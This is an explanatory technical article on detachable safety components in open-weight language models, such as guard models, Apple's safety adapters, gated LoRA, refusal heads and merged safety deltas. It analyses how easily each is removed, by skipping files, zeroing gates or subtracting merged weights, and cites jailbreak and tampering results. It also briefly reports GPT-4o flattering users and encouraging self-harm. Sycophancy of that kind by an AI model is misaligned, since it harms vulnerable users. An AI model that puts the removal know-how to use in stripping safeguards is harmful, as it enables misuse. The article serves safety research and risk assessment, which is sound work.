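# Detachable safety components in open-weight AI models and how easily they are removed

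## Released weights and the ways of adding safety to a model

A detachable safety component is a part that a developer adds to a language model to stop harmful use, but that others can leave out without changing how the rest of the model works. It may be a small trained module attached to the model, an extra output that classifies requests, or a slight change to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whether others can leave the component out matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. These models are often called open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases omit the training data and training code.

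Safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report 2026, but the effort varies a great deal. A user may only have to skip a file, or may have to train the model on specialised material. Researchers working on detachable safety study how much that effort depends on where in the model the safety component is located.

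### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers many times and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights, also called parameters, are the fixed numbers it uses in these transformations. Most of them are in weight matrices, rectangular tables that the model multiplies by one list of numbers to get another. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers. They take up about 61 gibibytes and fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

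Activations are the numbers that the model computes along the way. They change with every input and exist only while the model runs. For each token the model carries one long list of activations from the first layer to the last, 2,880 numbers in the case of gpt-oss-120b. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. A layer has two blocks, an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward block (MLP) that works on each token separately. Each block multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input and adds its result back in. Leaving aside a normalisation step, and writing x for the stream as it enters a layer:

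x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The stream at any point is therefore the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the earlier blocks have added. Each block's addition stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses this property to trace how single components contribute to a refusal. If an early component adds a vector that marks a request as harmful, every later layer can use that vector. A person running the model can also inspect the stream at any layer and change it.

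*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses d for the width of the residual stream and d_h for the much smaller width of an attention head. Matrices of size d × d_h map the stream into the head, and a matrix of size d_h × d maps the head's output back to the stream. A safety component that produces a vector of width d can therefore attach to the stream almost anywhere.

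### Fine-tuning and refusal training

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This stage, pre-training, gives it most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as changing the weights from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. Training searches for the ΔΦ that makes the desired answers most probable, token by token, given the prompts.

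Refusal training is fine-tuning in which some of the prompts are harmful and the desired answer to those is a refusal. In its simplest form, the model learns to imitate a mix of good answers to ordinary prompts and polite refusals of harmful ones. Few refusals are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a model answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely after training on examples of which about 5% were refusals. The ordinary examples are essential. A comparison model in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), trained only on some 700 harmful prompts with refusals, passed the tests that used only harmful requests but refused too many harmless ones to be deployable.

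More elaborate methods add written reasoning before the decision to answer or refuse, or train on pairs of a better and a worse answer. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens those that earn a high score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's family of safety classifiers, describes applying this to a model with four billion parameters, with eight sampled answers for each prompt.

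All these methods act on the same weights that hold the model's grammar, facts and skills, and they create no separate refusal file. Refusal may still be spread unevenly through those weights, and researchers have had to measure whether it is.

### LoRA, a change small enough to ship separately

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most common way to fine-tune a model without altering its original weights. It is an adapter, a small trained module attached to a model (the backbone) whose own weights stay frozen. Hu and colleagues took a frozen weight matrix W and added the product of two thin matrices:

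W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k, and the constant α sets the strength of the change. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values in a LoRA adapter as its rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix therefore has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trained values, or 0.78% of the matrix's 16,777,216 entries. Hu and colleagues saved even more on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They used rank 4 on only some of the matrices, which reduced the file that stores one adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

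A publisher can ship B and A as a separate file or add their product into W beforehand. With a separate file, a user who does not load it has the original backbone. Merged weights look like any others, but merging is addition and can be reversed by subtraction. Hu and colleagues present this as a convenience, because a user can subtract BA to recover W and then add the adapter for another task. Someone with only the merged matrix needs either the adapter or the original W to undo the merge, and many developers publish the original as a base model.

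Older adapters put extra layers inside the network that cannot be merged into its weights. These layers also slow the network down. Hu and colleagues found that a medium-sized GPT-2 took 21% and 30% longer to process single short inputs with two such designs. A gate, a small network that sets how strongly an adapter acts on a given input, also rules out a permanent merge, because the adapter's contribution varies between requests.

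### What the downloader can do and the publisher cannot

Anyone with a model's weights can run it with different surrounding code and leave out any filter that came with it. They can also edit the weights directly, read and alter the activations during a run, or train the model further. Changing a released model's weights or activations to weaken its safeguards is usually called tampering. Some tampering requires no training, but even that takes more work than leaving out a filter that sits outside the model.

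Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the advisory group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, observe that a publisher cannot monitor how people use the weights or trace misuse to its source. The publisher also cannot undo the release. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that after publication it cannot add further protection or revoke anyone's access.

When a company serves a model over an API, an interface through which users send requests to the company's own computers, it can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, limit or close accounts, and quickly replace the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went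 back to the previous version. It could not do this for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. A hosting site can take down an open-weight model, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies keep working.

The difference between open and closed models is less sharp in practice. Users jailbreak closed models too, with prompts that get around a refusal, and Tse and colleagues note that some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to override a hosted model's safeguards. But the provider still holds the weights and can stop the service.

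Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with the resources of a model developer. Ordinary users do not need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, because one capable team can strip them and publish the modified model for others to download. Size gives the largest open models some protection, since they take substantial computing power to run and fine-tune, but a safeguard in a smaller model has to withstand the most capable person who tries to remove it.

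### Five places where safety can sit

Safeguards for a language model can sit in five places, here listed from the outside inwards:

1. In a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. The one in *WildGuard* (2024) judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Qwen3Guard is a later example.
2. In a module attached to the backbone, such as an adapter, an extra output head or a gate.
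3. In a small change to the backbone's weights. *C-ΔΘ* computes one restricted to the parts of the network involved in refusing. The difference between a model's weights before and after safety training is its safety delta.
4. In refusal behaviour that many parts of the network can each sustain when others fail, or distributed safety.
5. In the absence of dangerous knowledge, because the developer kept the material out of the training data. OpenAI filtered the pre-training data of gpt-oss in this way, above all for hazardous biological knowledge.

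External filters, such as guard models, offer the publisher of an open-weight model little protection. Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. They are still useful to a business that wants protection, and OpenAI expects some companies that deploy gpt-oss to add their own safeguards. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, since Tse and colleagues argue that no user can reactivate a capability the model never acquired. But a user may still supply the missing information through a search tool or documents placed in the prompt, and data filtering does not prevent the model from using it.

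This ordering is by location, and it may not match how hard each component is to remove. Ordinary refusal training can alter weights throughout the network and still produce refusals that depend on a single direction in the residual stream, the refusal direction. Conversely, a designer could train a backbone to rely on its attached module, so that the model breaks when a user leaves the module out. Such a module would not be detachable, even though it sits near the outside.

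*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards differently, by how much control over deployment each one requires. Content filters and access rules work only when a provider controls the running system, while refusal training and missing knowledge are part of the weights and remain after release. This explains why filters and access rules are lost first, but it does not rank the other safeguards by how easily they are removed.

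Casper and colleagues argue that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the practical aim is to make this onerous. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, measured by the effort needed to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful. A published design shows which part a user could omit, but not how the model would behave without it. Measurements inside a model can locate what its refusals depend on. Experiments with a stated budget are needed to measure how much effort removal takes, and the modified models already in circulation show what people actually do.

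### When a removal counts as successful

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rate before the attack and which requests were tested. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three kinds of refusal training to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested each resulting model on two sets of harmful requests and one set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

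| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, 2,000 adversarial requests | Attack success, 420 requests in seven styles | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Preference between answers | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |

The base model had no refusal training and still gave no harmful answer to more than a third of the 420 requests, so 100% is the wrong baseline for a stripped model. The version trained on preferences answers almost none of the requests in one set but a fifth of those in the other. It also learned from a different set of prompts, so method alone may not explain its lead. Over-refusal, shown in the last column, is a real drawback, but its extent varies. With reasoning added, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests, with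 an attack success rate of 7.9% on the 420.

A human or automated judge must also decide what counts as an answer. The judge has to read the whole response, not just check the first sentence for an apology. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined 110 harmful requests put to a model after harmful fine-tuning. For 68 of them, the model's probability of opening with a refusal was between 0.6 and 0.9, and in 52 of those 68 it went on to produce harmful content. The judge should also be independent of the training, which is why the developers of Qwen3Guard had two other classifiers score their four-billion-parameter model.

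Heavy tampering may leave a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its general ability, and even a careful judge can mistake such a model for a dangerous one. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts tampering as successful only if compliance with harmful requests rises while general ability largely survives. Its main comparison allowed a relative loss of at most 10% on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Without such a limit, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful after full fine-tuning had fallen from 59% to 18% on that exam, so counting it as a success would overstate what the attacker had gained.

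Dombrowski and colleagues include a model's usefulness in their measure by multiplying the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on test questions about related knowledge. In an invented example, a model with 60% accuracy that complies 5% of the time scores 0.03. Tampering that raises compliance to 95% brings the score to 0.57 if accuracy stays the same, but only to 0.24 if accuracy drops to 25%. Even 0.24 overstates the attacker's success, because the questions offer four choices and a model that guesses at random gets a quarter of them right.

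## Reading the design: safety adapters, extra heads and gates

For some safety components, the published equations are enough to determine what model remains when a user leaves the component out. Suppose a developer freezes a backbone with weights θ and trains a safety component with separate weights φ. If every term containing φ can be set to zero, leaving only the backbone's own output, then the model without the component is the backbone. This follows from the design, so nobody has to run an attack to show it.

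The argument depends on the backbone's weights being frozen while the component was trained, because a frozen backbone cannot have learned to rely on the component. It establishes which model remains after the component is removed, but finding out how that model behaves requires testing the backbone alone. Papers usually report that result as the baseline their method improves on.

### Guard models

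A guard model is the simplest case because only the surrounding code connects it to the main model. Without that code, the main model's output reaches the user unchanged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), like Casper and colleagues, describes such safeguards as trivial to disable on open-weight models. Some users of the image generator Stable Diffusion disabled its safety checker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the main concern.

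Guard models also take a lot of compute to run. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) report in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that the widely used open ones have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, so a guard can be as large as the model it checks. Small guards need less compute but make more mistakes. The 400-million-parameter classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that look harmful, whereas a general model with eight billion parameters, prompted to do the same job, flagged 2–3%. The compute that guards need led several groups to build safety components that reuse the backbone's own computation.

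### Apple's safety adapters

At Apple, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, built two kinds of adapter and then combined them. The first is a classifier:

ŝ = S(h(x, y | θ) | φ)

Here h stands for the backbone's hidden states, the activations it computes while processing a prompt x and an answer y, and ŝ is the classifier's estimate of whether x and y are safe. The simplest version is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the hidden states at one layer. The most elaborate is a small side network that takes input from every layer of the backbone and has hidden states one sixteenth as wide. In both versions information flows only from the backbone to the classifier, so deleting the classifier cannot change the backbone's output.

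The side network added less than 1% to the backbone's computation, compared with 100% for a separate guard of the backbone's size. Krishna and colleagues compared the two on four tasks, the hardest of which was spotting summaries that contradict their source. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random bad example above a random good one. The side network scored 0.88 to 0.90, a stand-alone guard of similar size scored 0.59 to 0.62, and the full-sized guards scored 0.88 to 0.93. The side network made an unoptimised implementation about 5% slower, so the saving in time is a little smaller than the saving in computation.

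The second adapter changes the text itself. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The adapter produces its own logits from the backbone's hidden states, and the system mixes the two sets:

p(next token) = softmax[λ z_backbone + (1 − λ) z_adapter]

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. In an invented example, the backbone gives the first word of a compliant answer a logit of 5 and the first word of a refusal a logit of 2, while the adapter gives them 1 and 6. With λ = 0.4, the mixed logits are 2.6 and 4.4, which makes refusal about six times as likely as compliance. With λ = 1, the mixed logits equal the backbone's 5 and 2, and compliance is about twenty times as likely as refusal.

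In the combined system, the classifier sets λ. When it rates a prompt safe, λ is 1 and the user gets the backbone's answer. When it rates the prompt unsafe, λ drops, to 0 in the main results, and the alignment adapter takes over. Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model they chose because it had no explicit safety training. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful a model's answers to harmful prompts are, fell from 0.58 to 0.04. The model kept 98% of its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following. An ordinary LoRA adapter reached the same StrongREJECT score but kept only 90% on MT-Bench. The two Apple adapters together add less than 2% to the computation.

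At λ = 1 the adapter's term disappears, leaving softmax(z_backbone), which is Zephyr-7B as its developers released it. The results table lists this setting, with the StrongREJECT score of 0.58 and safe responses to only 15% of the requests in JailbreakBench, another set of harmful prompts. With both adapters running, 74% of the JailbreakBench responses were safe. Krishna and colleagues did not test removal by a hostile user. They present the adjustable λ as an advantage, because an operator can change the strength of the safety training without repeating it.

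### A gate on a LoRA adapter

*CLEAR* (2026), published in August, puts the safety component inside the backbone's layers. It adds a LoRA update ΔW to some of the attention matrices and multiplies it by the output of a gate:

h' = (W + gΔW)h

In this equation h is the input to a frozen matrix W, h' is the result, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. The system first runs the prompt through the backbone with the adapter switched off. It averages the hidden states from three layers, and a small network turns the average into g. It then generates the whole answer using that same value of g in every adapted matrix.

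The adapter was trained only on harmful prompts paired with safe replies. The gate was trained on both harmful and harmless prompts, with a penalty whenever it didn't score a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one by a set margin. The paper gives the gate's size as 664,129 parameters, which matches the version for Gemma-2-2B. The gate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct must have about 2.1 million, because the gated model has that many more trained parameters than the same LoRA without a gate. Both gates are far smaller than Llama Guard 3, a guard model with eight billion parameters.

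*CLEAR* compares the gated adapter with two methods that change the model for every prompt. Attack success here is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, that the model answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU is an exam covering many subjects.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
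| Backbone alone | 32.25% | 2.80% | 75.06% | 66.76% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.00% | 10.80% | 66.34% | 63.86% |
| Always-on LoRA | 0.00% | 6.40% | 66.72% | 64.18% |
| Gated LoRA | 0.50% | 4.80% | 73.46% | 63.62% |

The gate preserves most of the mathematical ability that the always-on adapter loses, but the gated model has the lowest MMLU score of the four models.

Suppose one entry of W is 0.80 and the adapter's entry in the same place is −0.30. A harmful prompt with g = 0.9 changes the entry to 0.80 − 0.27 = 0.53, while a harmless one with g = 0.1 changes it to 0.77. Removing the adapter has the same effect as setting g = 0, which returns the entry to 0.80. The same holds for every entry of every adapted matrix, so W + 0·ΔW = W and the model is again the frozen Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its attack success rate of 32.25%.

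This is a deduction, because *CLEAR* reports no experiment that removes the gate or the adapter, although its first table row measures the model that would be left. There is little doubt that removal would leave that model, because the system already runs the backbone without the adapter each time it computes g.

The paper reports one attack on the model's internals, in which an attacker slightly perturbed the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B to push it towards harmful answers. The attack succeeded in 0.0%, 7.1% and 18.4% of cases at three depths in the gated model, which had an extra step that pulls hidden states back towards those of harmless prompts. Against an always-on LoRA, it succeeded in 54%, 48% and 31% of cases. But this attacker left the gate, the adapter and the extra step in place, so the result does not apply to a user who omits them. One limitation listed in the paper is closer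 to that case, because harmful prompts with low gate scores can bypass the adapter entirely, as every prompt does when a user omits it.

### Components that act while the model is answering

A gate that reads only the prompt can miss an answer that turns harmful halfway through. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the gate open and close during the answer, in models that take images as well as text. At each token, a linear classifier reads the last layer's hidden state. If it estimates that the answer is about to become unsafe, a LoRA adapter switches on for the next eight tokens. The adapter was trained on answers that break off just before the harmful part and then continue safely.

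Ma and colleagues present it as an advantage of their design that, while the gate is closed, the model chooses its next token exactly as the frozen backbone would. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the gated adapter raised the average score on five safety tests from 86.56 to 88.88 and left general ability almost unchanged, at 67.64 compared with 67.85 without the adapter. When the same adapter was always on, the safety average reached 89.41, but general ability fell to 60.44.

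Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, place the safety component at the end of the network. Their method, SafeSwitch, adds a refusal head, T_R, which is a matrix the same size as T, the output matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits. One small classifier estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and another estimates the probability that the model will comply. If the product of the two exceeds 0.5, the model uses T + T_R, and otherwise it uses T alone. With the refusal head, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals that included an explanation rose from 33% to 70%.

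On the same model, compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench fell from 58.11% to 6.56%. That figure somewhat overstates the method's effectiveness, because the refusal head had trained on instructions from SORRY-Bench as well as a second benchmark. When Han and colleagues trained it on the second benchmark only, compliance on SORRY-Bench was 29.56%. They suggest that users adjust the 0.5 threshold to make answers more cautious or less restricted, which leaves the strength of the safeguard up to the user. Without the refusal head, the "otherwise" case applies to every request and the original output matrix produces all the text.

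*HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) redacts harmful words instead of refusing. One set of small modules detects whether the text as a whole has become harmful, and a second network, the router, scores each token. When both scores pass their thresholds, the user sees a redaction mark in place of the token. Under five kinds of jailbreak, attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 11.6–40.0% to 0.9–6.8%. The router's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful tokens it catches with the share of its redactions that are correct, was about 0.90 or higher under the more lenient of two scoring rules. The largest loss on a general exam was 1.4 points.

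However, the published algorithm feeds the original token back into the model instead of the redaction mark, so the backbone predicts each new word from the unredacted text. It generates the same harmful answer whether or not the router is running. The router changes only what appears on the screen, so it works much like an output filter, even though it reads the model's internal states.

### What remains depends on the backbone

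Without the safety component, each of these designs is just the frozen backbone. How dangerous that is depends on which backbone the designers chose. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The tests differ in their requests and judges, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Design | Backbone | Test | With the component | Backbone alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
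| Krishna and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | JailbreakBench | 26% | 85% |
| Han and colleagues | Ministral-8B | SORRY-Bench | 7.6% | 80.9% |
| Mei and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Five kinds of jailbreak | 2.1–15.2% | 60.1–82.7% |
| *CLEAR* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HarmBench | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | HADES (text and images) | 1.7% | 5.1% |

Zephyr-7B refuses almost no harmful requests on its own, so removing the adapters from Apple's system removes nearly all of its safety. Qwen3.5-9B already refuses most harmful requests, and it still does so if a user leaves out the gated adapter. That adapter is just as detachable as Apple's, but it provides only a small part of the total safety.

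A backbone may also have had earlier safety training. *CLEAR* reports that Alpaca-7B answered 42.00% of the HarmBench requests and a version with safety training answered 22.50%. Adding the gated adapter to the safety-trained version lowered the rate to 0.50%. Leaving out the adapter would return the rate to 22.50%, not 42.00%, because the earlier training remains in the backbone's weights.

A low attack success rate can mislead here too. Among four Qwen2.5 models in the same paper, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest attack success rate on its bare backbone, at 6.25%. But much of this apparent safety came from a general tendency to refuse, since the model also refused 48.8% of harmless requests that look suspicious, compared with 4.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

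### The case for separate safety components

The designers had good reasons to keep safety separate from the rest of the model. Most of these reasons apply when the deployer (the person or company running the model) wants the safeguard to work and users can reach the model only through prompts.

One reason to use a separate safety component is that the deployer can update it independently. Krishna and colleagues point out that when safety training is mixed into a model's weights, fixing a newly discovered weakness means retraining and redeploying the whole model. With an adapter, the developer replaces only the adapter, and different applications can use different safety policies on the same backbone. If the classifier is the weak point, the developer can improve that alone.

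A developer can replace the component without changing the backbone, but replacing the backbone can disrupt the component. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on one version of a model, set each to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran them unchanged on an updated version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it fell by at least half, which left the safeguard laxer than its operator believed.

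The update had shifted all the scores relative to a fixed threshold, but the probes could still tell harmful from harmless prompts. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 comparisons, so a routine check of ranking would have missed the problem. Shire and Kim restored the intended rate by setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts, which requires no new labels. Independent updating is therefore practical if someone rechecks the component after each change to the backbone.

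Another argument for such components is that they need little computation, and Anthropic and Google, which both run closed models, have made it too. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, which adds effectively nothing to the model's own computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They need far less computation than a second language model would, but probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. Google runs Gemini on its own computers, so customers cannot remove the probes.

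Conditional components also do less harm to ordinary performance. Always-on safety training changes the model's answers to harmless questions too, and gated designs avoid much of that. In Ma and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.5-9B, the gated version scored about seven points higher on general ability and less than one point lower on safety. A business might well choose the gated version for this reason, and a safeguard that users find tolerable is more likely to stay switched on.

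### When the deployer does not want the safeguard

With open weights, the person running the model may be the person the safeguard is meant to stop. Each advantage of a separate component then benefits that person. They can leave out the safety weights without damaging the rest of the model, and because the component adds to the backbone's normal computation, the model needs slightly less compute without it.

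Removing a safety adapter can also slightly improve a model's ordinary performance. By the figures in *CLEAR*, removing the gated adapter from Llama-3-8B-Instruct would raise MMLU from 63.62% to 66.76% and GSM8K from 73.46% to 75.06%, with none of the damage to general ability that Hossain and colleagues capped at 10%. In Apple's system, MMLU is 48.69% with the adapters and 51.20% without them. Removing the adapters requires neither harmful examples nor a training run.

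Publishers can make an ordinary LoRA safety patch harder to leave out by merging it into the model's weights, but they can't do this with a gated adapter because the gate's value changes with the input.

These designs work well against harmful prompts when the component is in place, which is how their makers tested them. But a publisher who releases such a system with open weights should judge the risk by the "backbone alone" figures. Even those understate the risk from a determined user, because the refusals that remain in Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 32.25% come from its ordinary safety training, and someone who has the weights can tamper with those as well.

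## Reading the design: safety as a small change to the weights

When a publisher merges a LoRA safety adapter into a model's weights, a user has no separate file to skip, but subtracting the safety delta, the difference between the weights before and after the merge, can still reverse it. Anyone who has the weights from before the merge can use them as they are, without calculating the delta.

### When the original weights are public

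This shortcut works only if the exact weights from just before the safety training are public. That is the case when a third party patches someone else's open-weight model, because the unpatched version is already public. A published base model, however, usually differs from the chat version in more than safety. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to both safety training and instruction tuning, which teaches a model to hold a conversation. A user who goes back to the base model loses both.

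Later training also makes the safety change harder to isolate. Suppose safety training lowers one weight from 0.80 to 0.75 and later training on medical text raises it to 0.77. Comparing the public files gives only the net change of −0.03, not how much each stage contributed. Resetting the weight to 0.80 removes the safeguard but also undoes the medical training, which the user may want to keep.

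A publisher can keep the original weights private, but others may still be able to recover them. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that someone with several merged LoRA versions of a hidden model can recover its weights almost exactly. They knew of no family of foundation models released as a set of such versions.

### LoRA as a safety patch

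Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, call LoRA a "plug-and-play" safety patch. They trained three open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, without any ordinary examples. They trained one version of each model through a LoRA adapter and another by updating every weight. The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and scores on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

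| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | As released | 18.30% | 54.48% | 45.8% |
| | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.49% | 45.6% |
| | Full | 0.05% | 9.34% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | As released | 40.05% | 70.43% | 71.2% |
| | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.47% | 70.2% |
| | Full | 0.05% | 67.22% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-7B | As released | 56.70% | 56.81% | 10.0% |
| | LoRA | 7.15% | 53.36% | 12.6% |
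| | Full | 0.00% | 6.25% | 0.4% |

Each MMLU question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Llama's 9.34% after full training therefore suggests that it was refusing questions rather than that it had forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the fully trained models often refused harmless instructions. Llama also kept nearly all of its score on a programming test. Adding 12,000 ordinary examples to the full training prevented the drop in its MMLU score, but attack success on Llama then fell only to 15.30%. LoRA avoided this trade-off without any ordinary examples.

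The patch also suits a developer who keeps finding new weaknesses. Mou and colleagues split their jailbreaks into three groups and added one group per round. Attack success on Llama fell to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%, while MMLU stayed at about 54%. But they fixed the jailbreak types in advance, so no attacker adapted to the patched model between rounds.

### Why the patch leaves other abilities intact

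Mou and colleagues explain these results with singular value decomposition, a way of splitting what a matrix does into independent parts. Every matrix has a set of input directions at right angles to one another. It measures how much of an input lies along each direction, multiplies that amount by a fixed number, the singular value, and sends the result out along a matching output direction. In symbols:

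W = USVᵀ

V holds the input directions, S holds the singular values, and U holds the output directions. The matrix most amplifies the directions with the largest singular values.

Let v be an input along one of the main directions of the original matrix W. If the safety update ΔW responds only to directions at right angles to v, then ΔWv = 0. The patched matrix therefore gives (W + ΔW)v = Wv, the same output as before the update.

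To check whether LoRA patches come close to this, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the matrix it modified. They measured the overlap between every pair, where 0 means the two directions are at right angles and 1 means they are the same. The largest overlaps were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. LoRA changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, but it moved the model's activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

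Eight directions are a small fraction of the thousands in the matrix. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, typically overlap by about 0.016, and the largest overlap among many random pairs is several times that. Values below 0.1 are therefore not far from chance, and the high overlap under full training is more informative. An update also cannot avoid everything the matrix does, because a full-rank matrix responds to every possible input. The measurements support only the weaker claim that the patch stays away from the few directions the matrix amplifies most.

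### Subtracting a patch and searching for one

A patch that does no harm when added also does no harm when subtracted exactly, because subtraction reverses any merge, whether or not the patch is orthogonal.

Mou and colleagues ran no removal experiment, and none is necessary, because taking out the LoRA patch restores the original Llama-3.1-8B. The first row of the table gives that model's scores: 18.30% attack success and 54.48% on MMLU. Subtracting the update from the fully trained version would also restore the original model, raising the MMLU score from 9.34% to 54.48%, even though that update interfered badly with the rest of the model. In both cases the user gets back a chat model that still has Meta's own safety training.

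Orthogonality could matter to a user who lacks the original weights and has to find the safety delta inside the merged ones. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that finding it is easy. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. For each model, they computed both the full difference between the base and aligned versions and the change from safety tuning alone, so that instruction tuning could not account for all their results.

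They then trained the models further, on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay in the strongest directions of the earlier delta. Compared with an equal share of random directions, this part produced more mathematical skill after the mathematics training and more harmful answers after the harmful training. When they removed those directions from an update that mixed both kinds of training, both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell. Any change along the strongest directions of a safety delta thus seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

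This is compatible with the low overlaps that Mou and colleagues measured, because they compared a safety update with the weights that were already there, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with what the model learned afterwards. An update can avoid a matrix's strongest directions and still share its own directions with later training. The findings of Ponkshe and colleagues are evidence against the idea that a simple linear filter can remove safety from merged weights, but they don't apply to a user who can download the original.

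### Stable rank and the size of a safety change

A LoRA patch is small by design, but ordinary safety training has no such limit. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) measured how widely this training changes the weights of reasoning models. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and safety training often reduces this ability.

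The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, however small they are. Stable rank gives small singular values less weight. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of (100 + 1 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.03, because the largest value contributes nearly all of the sum. If all four values were equal, the stable rank would be 4.

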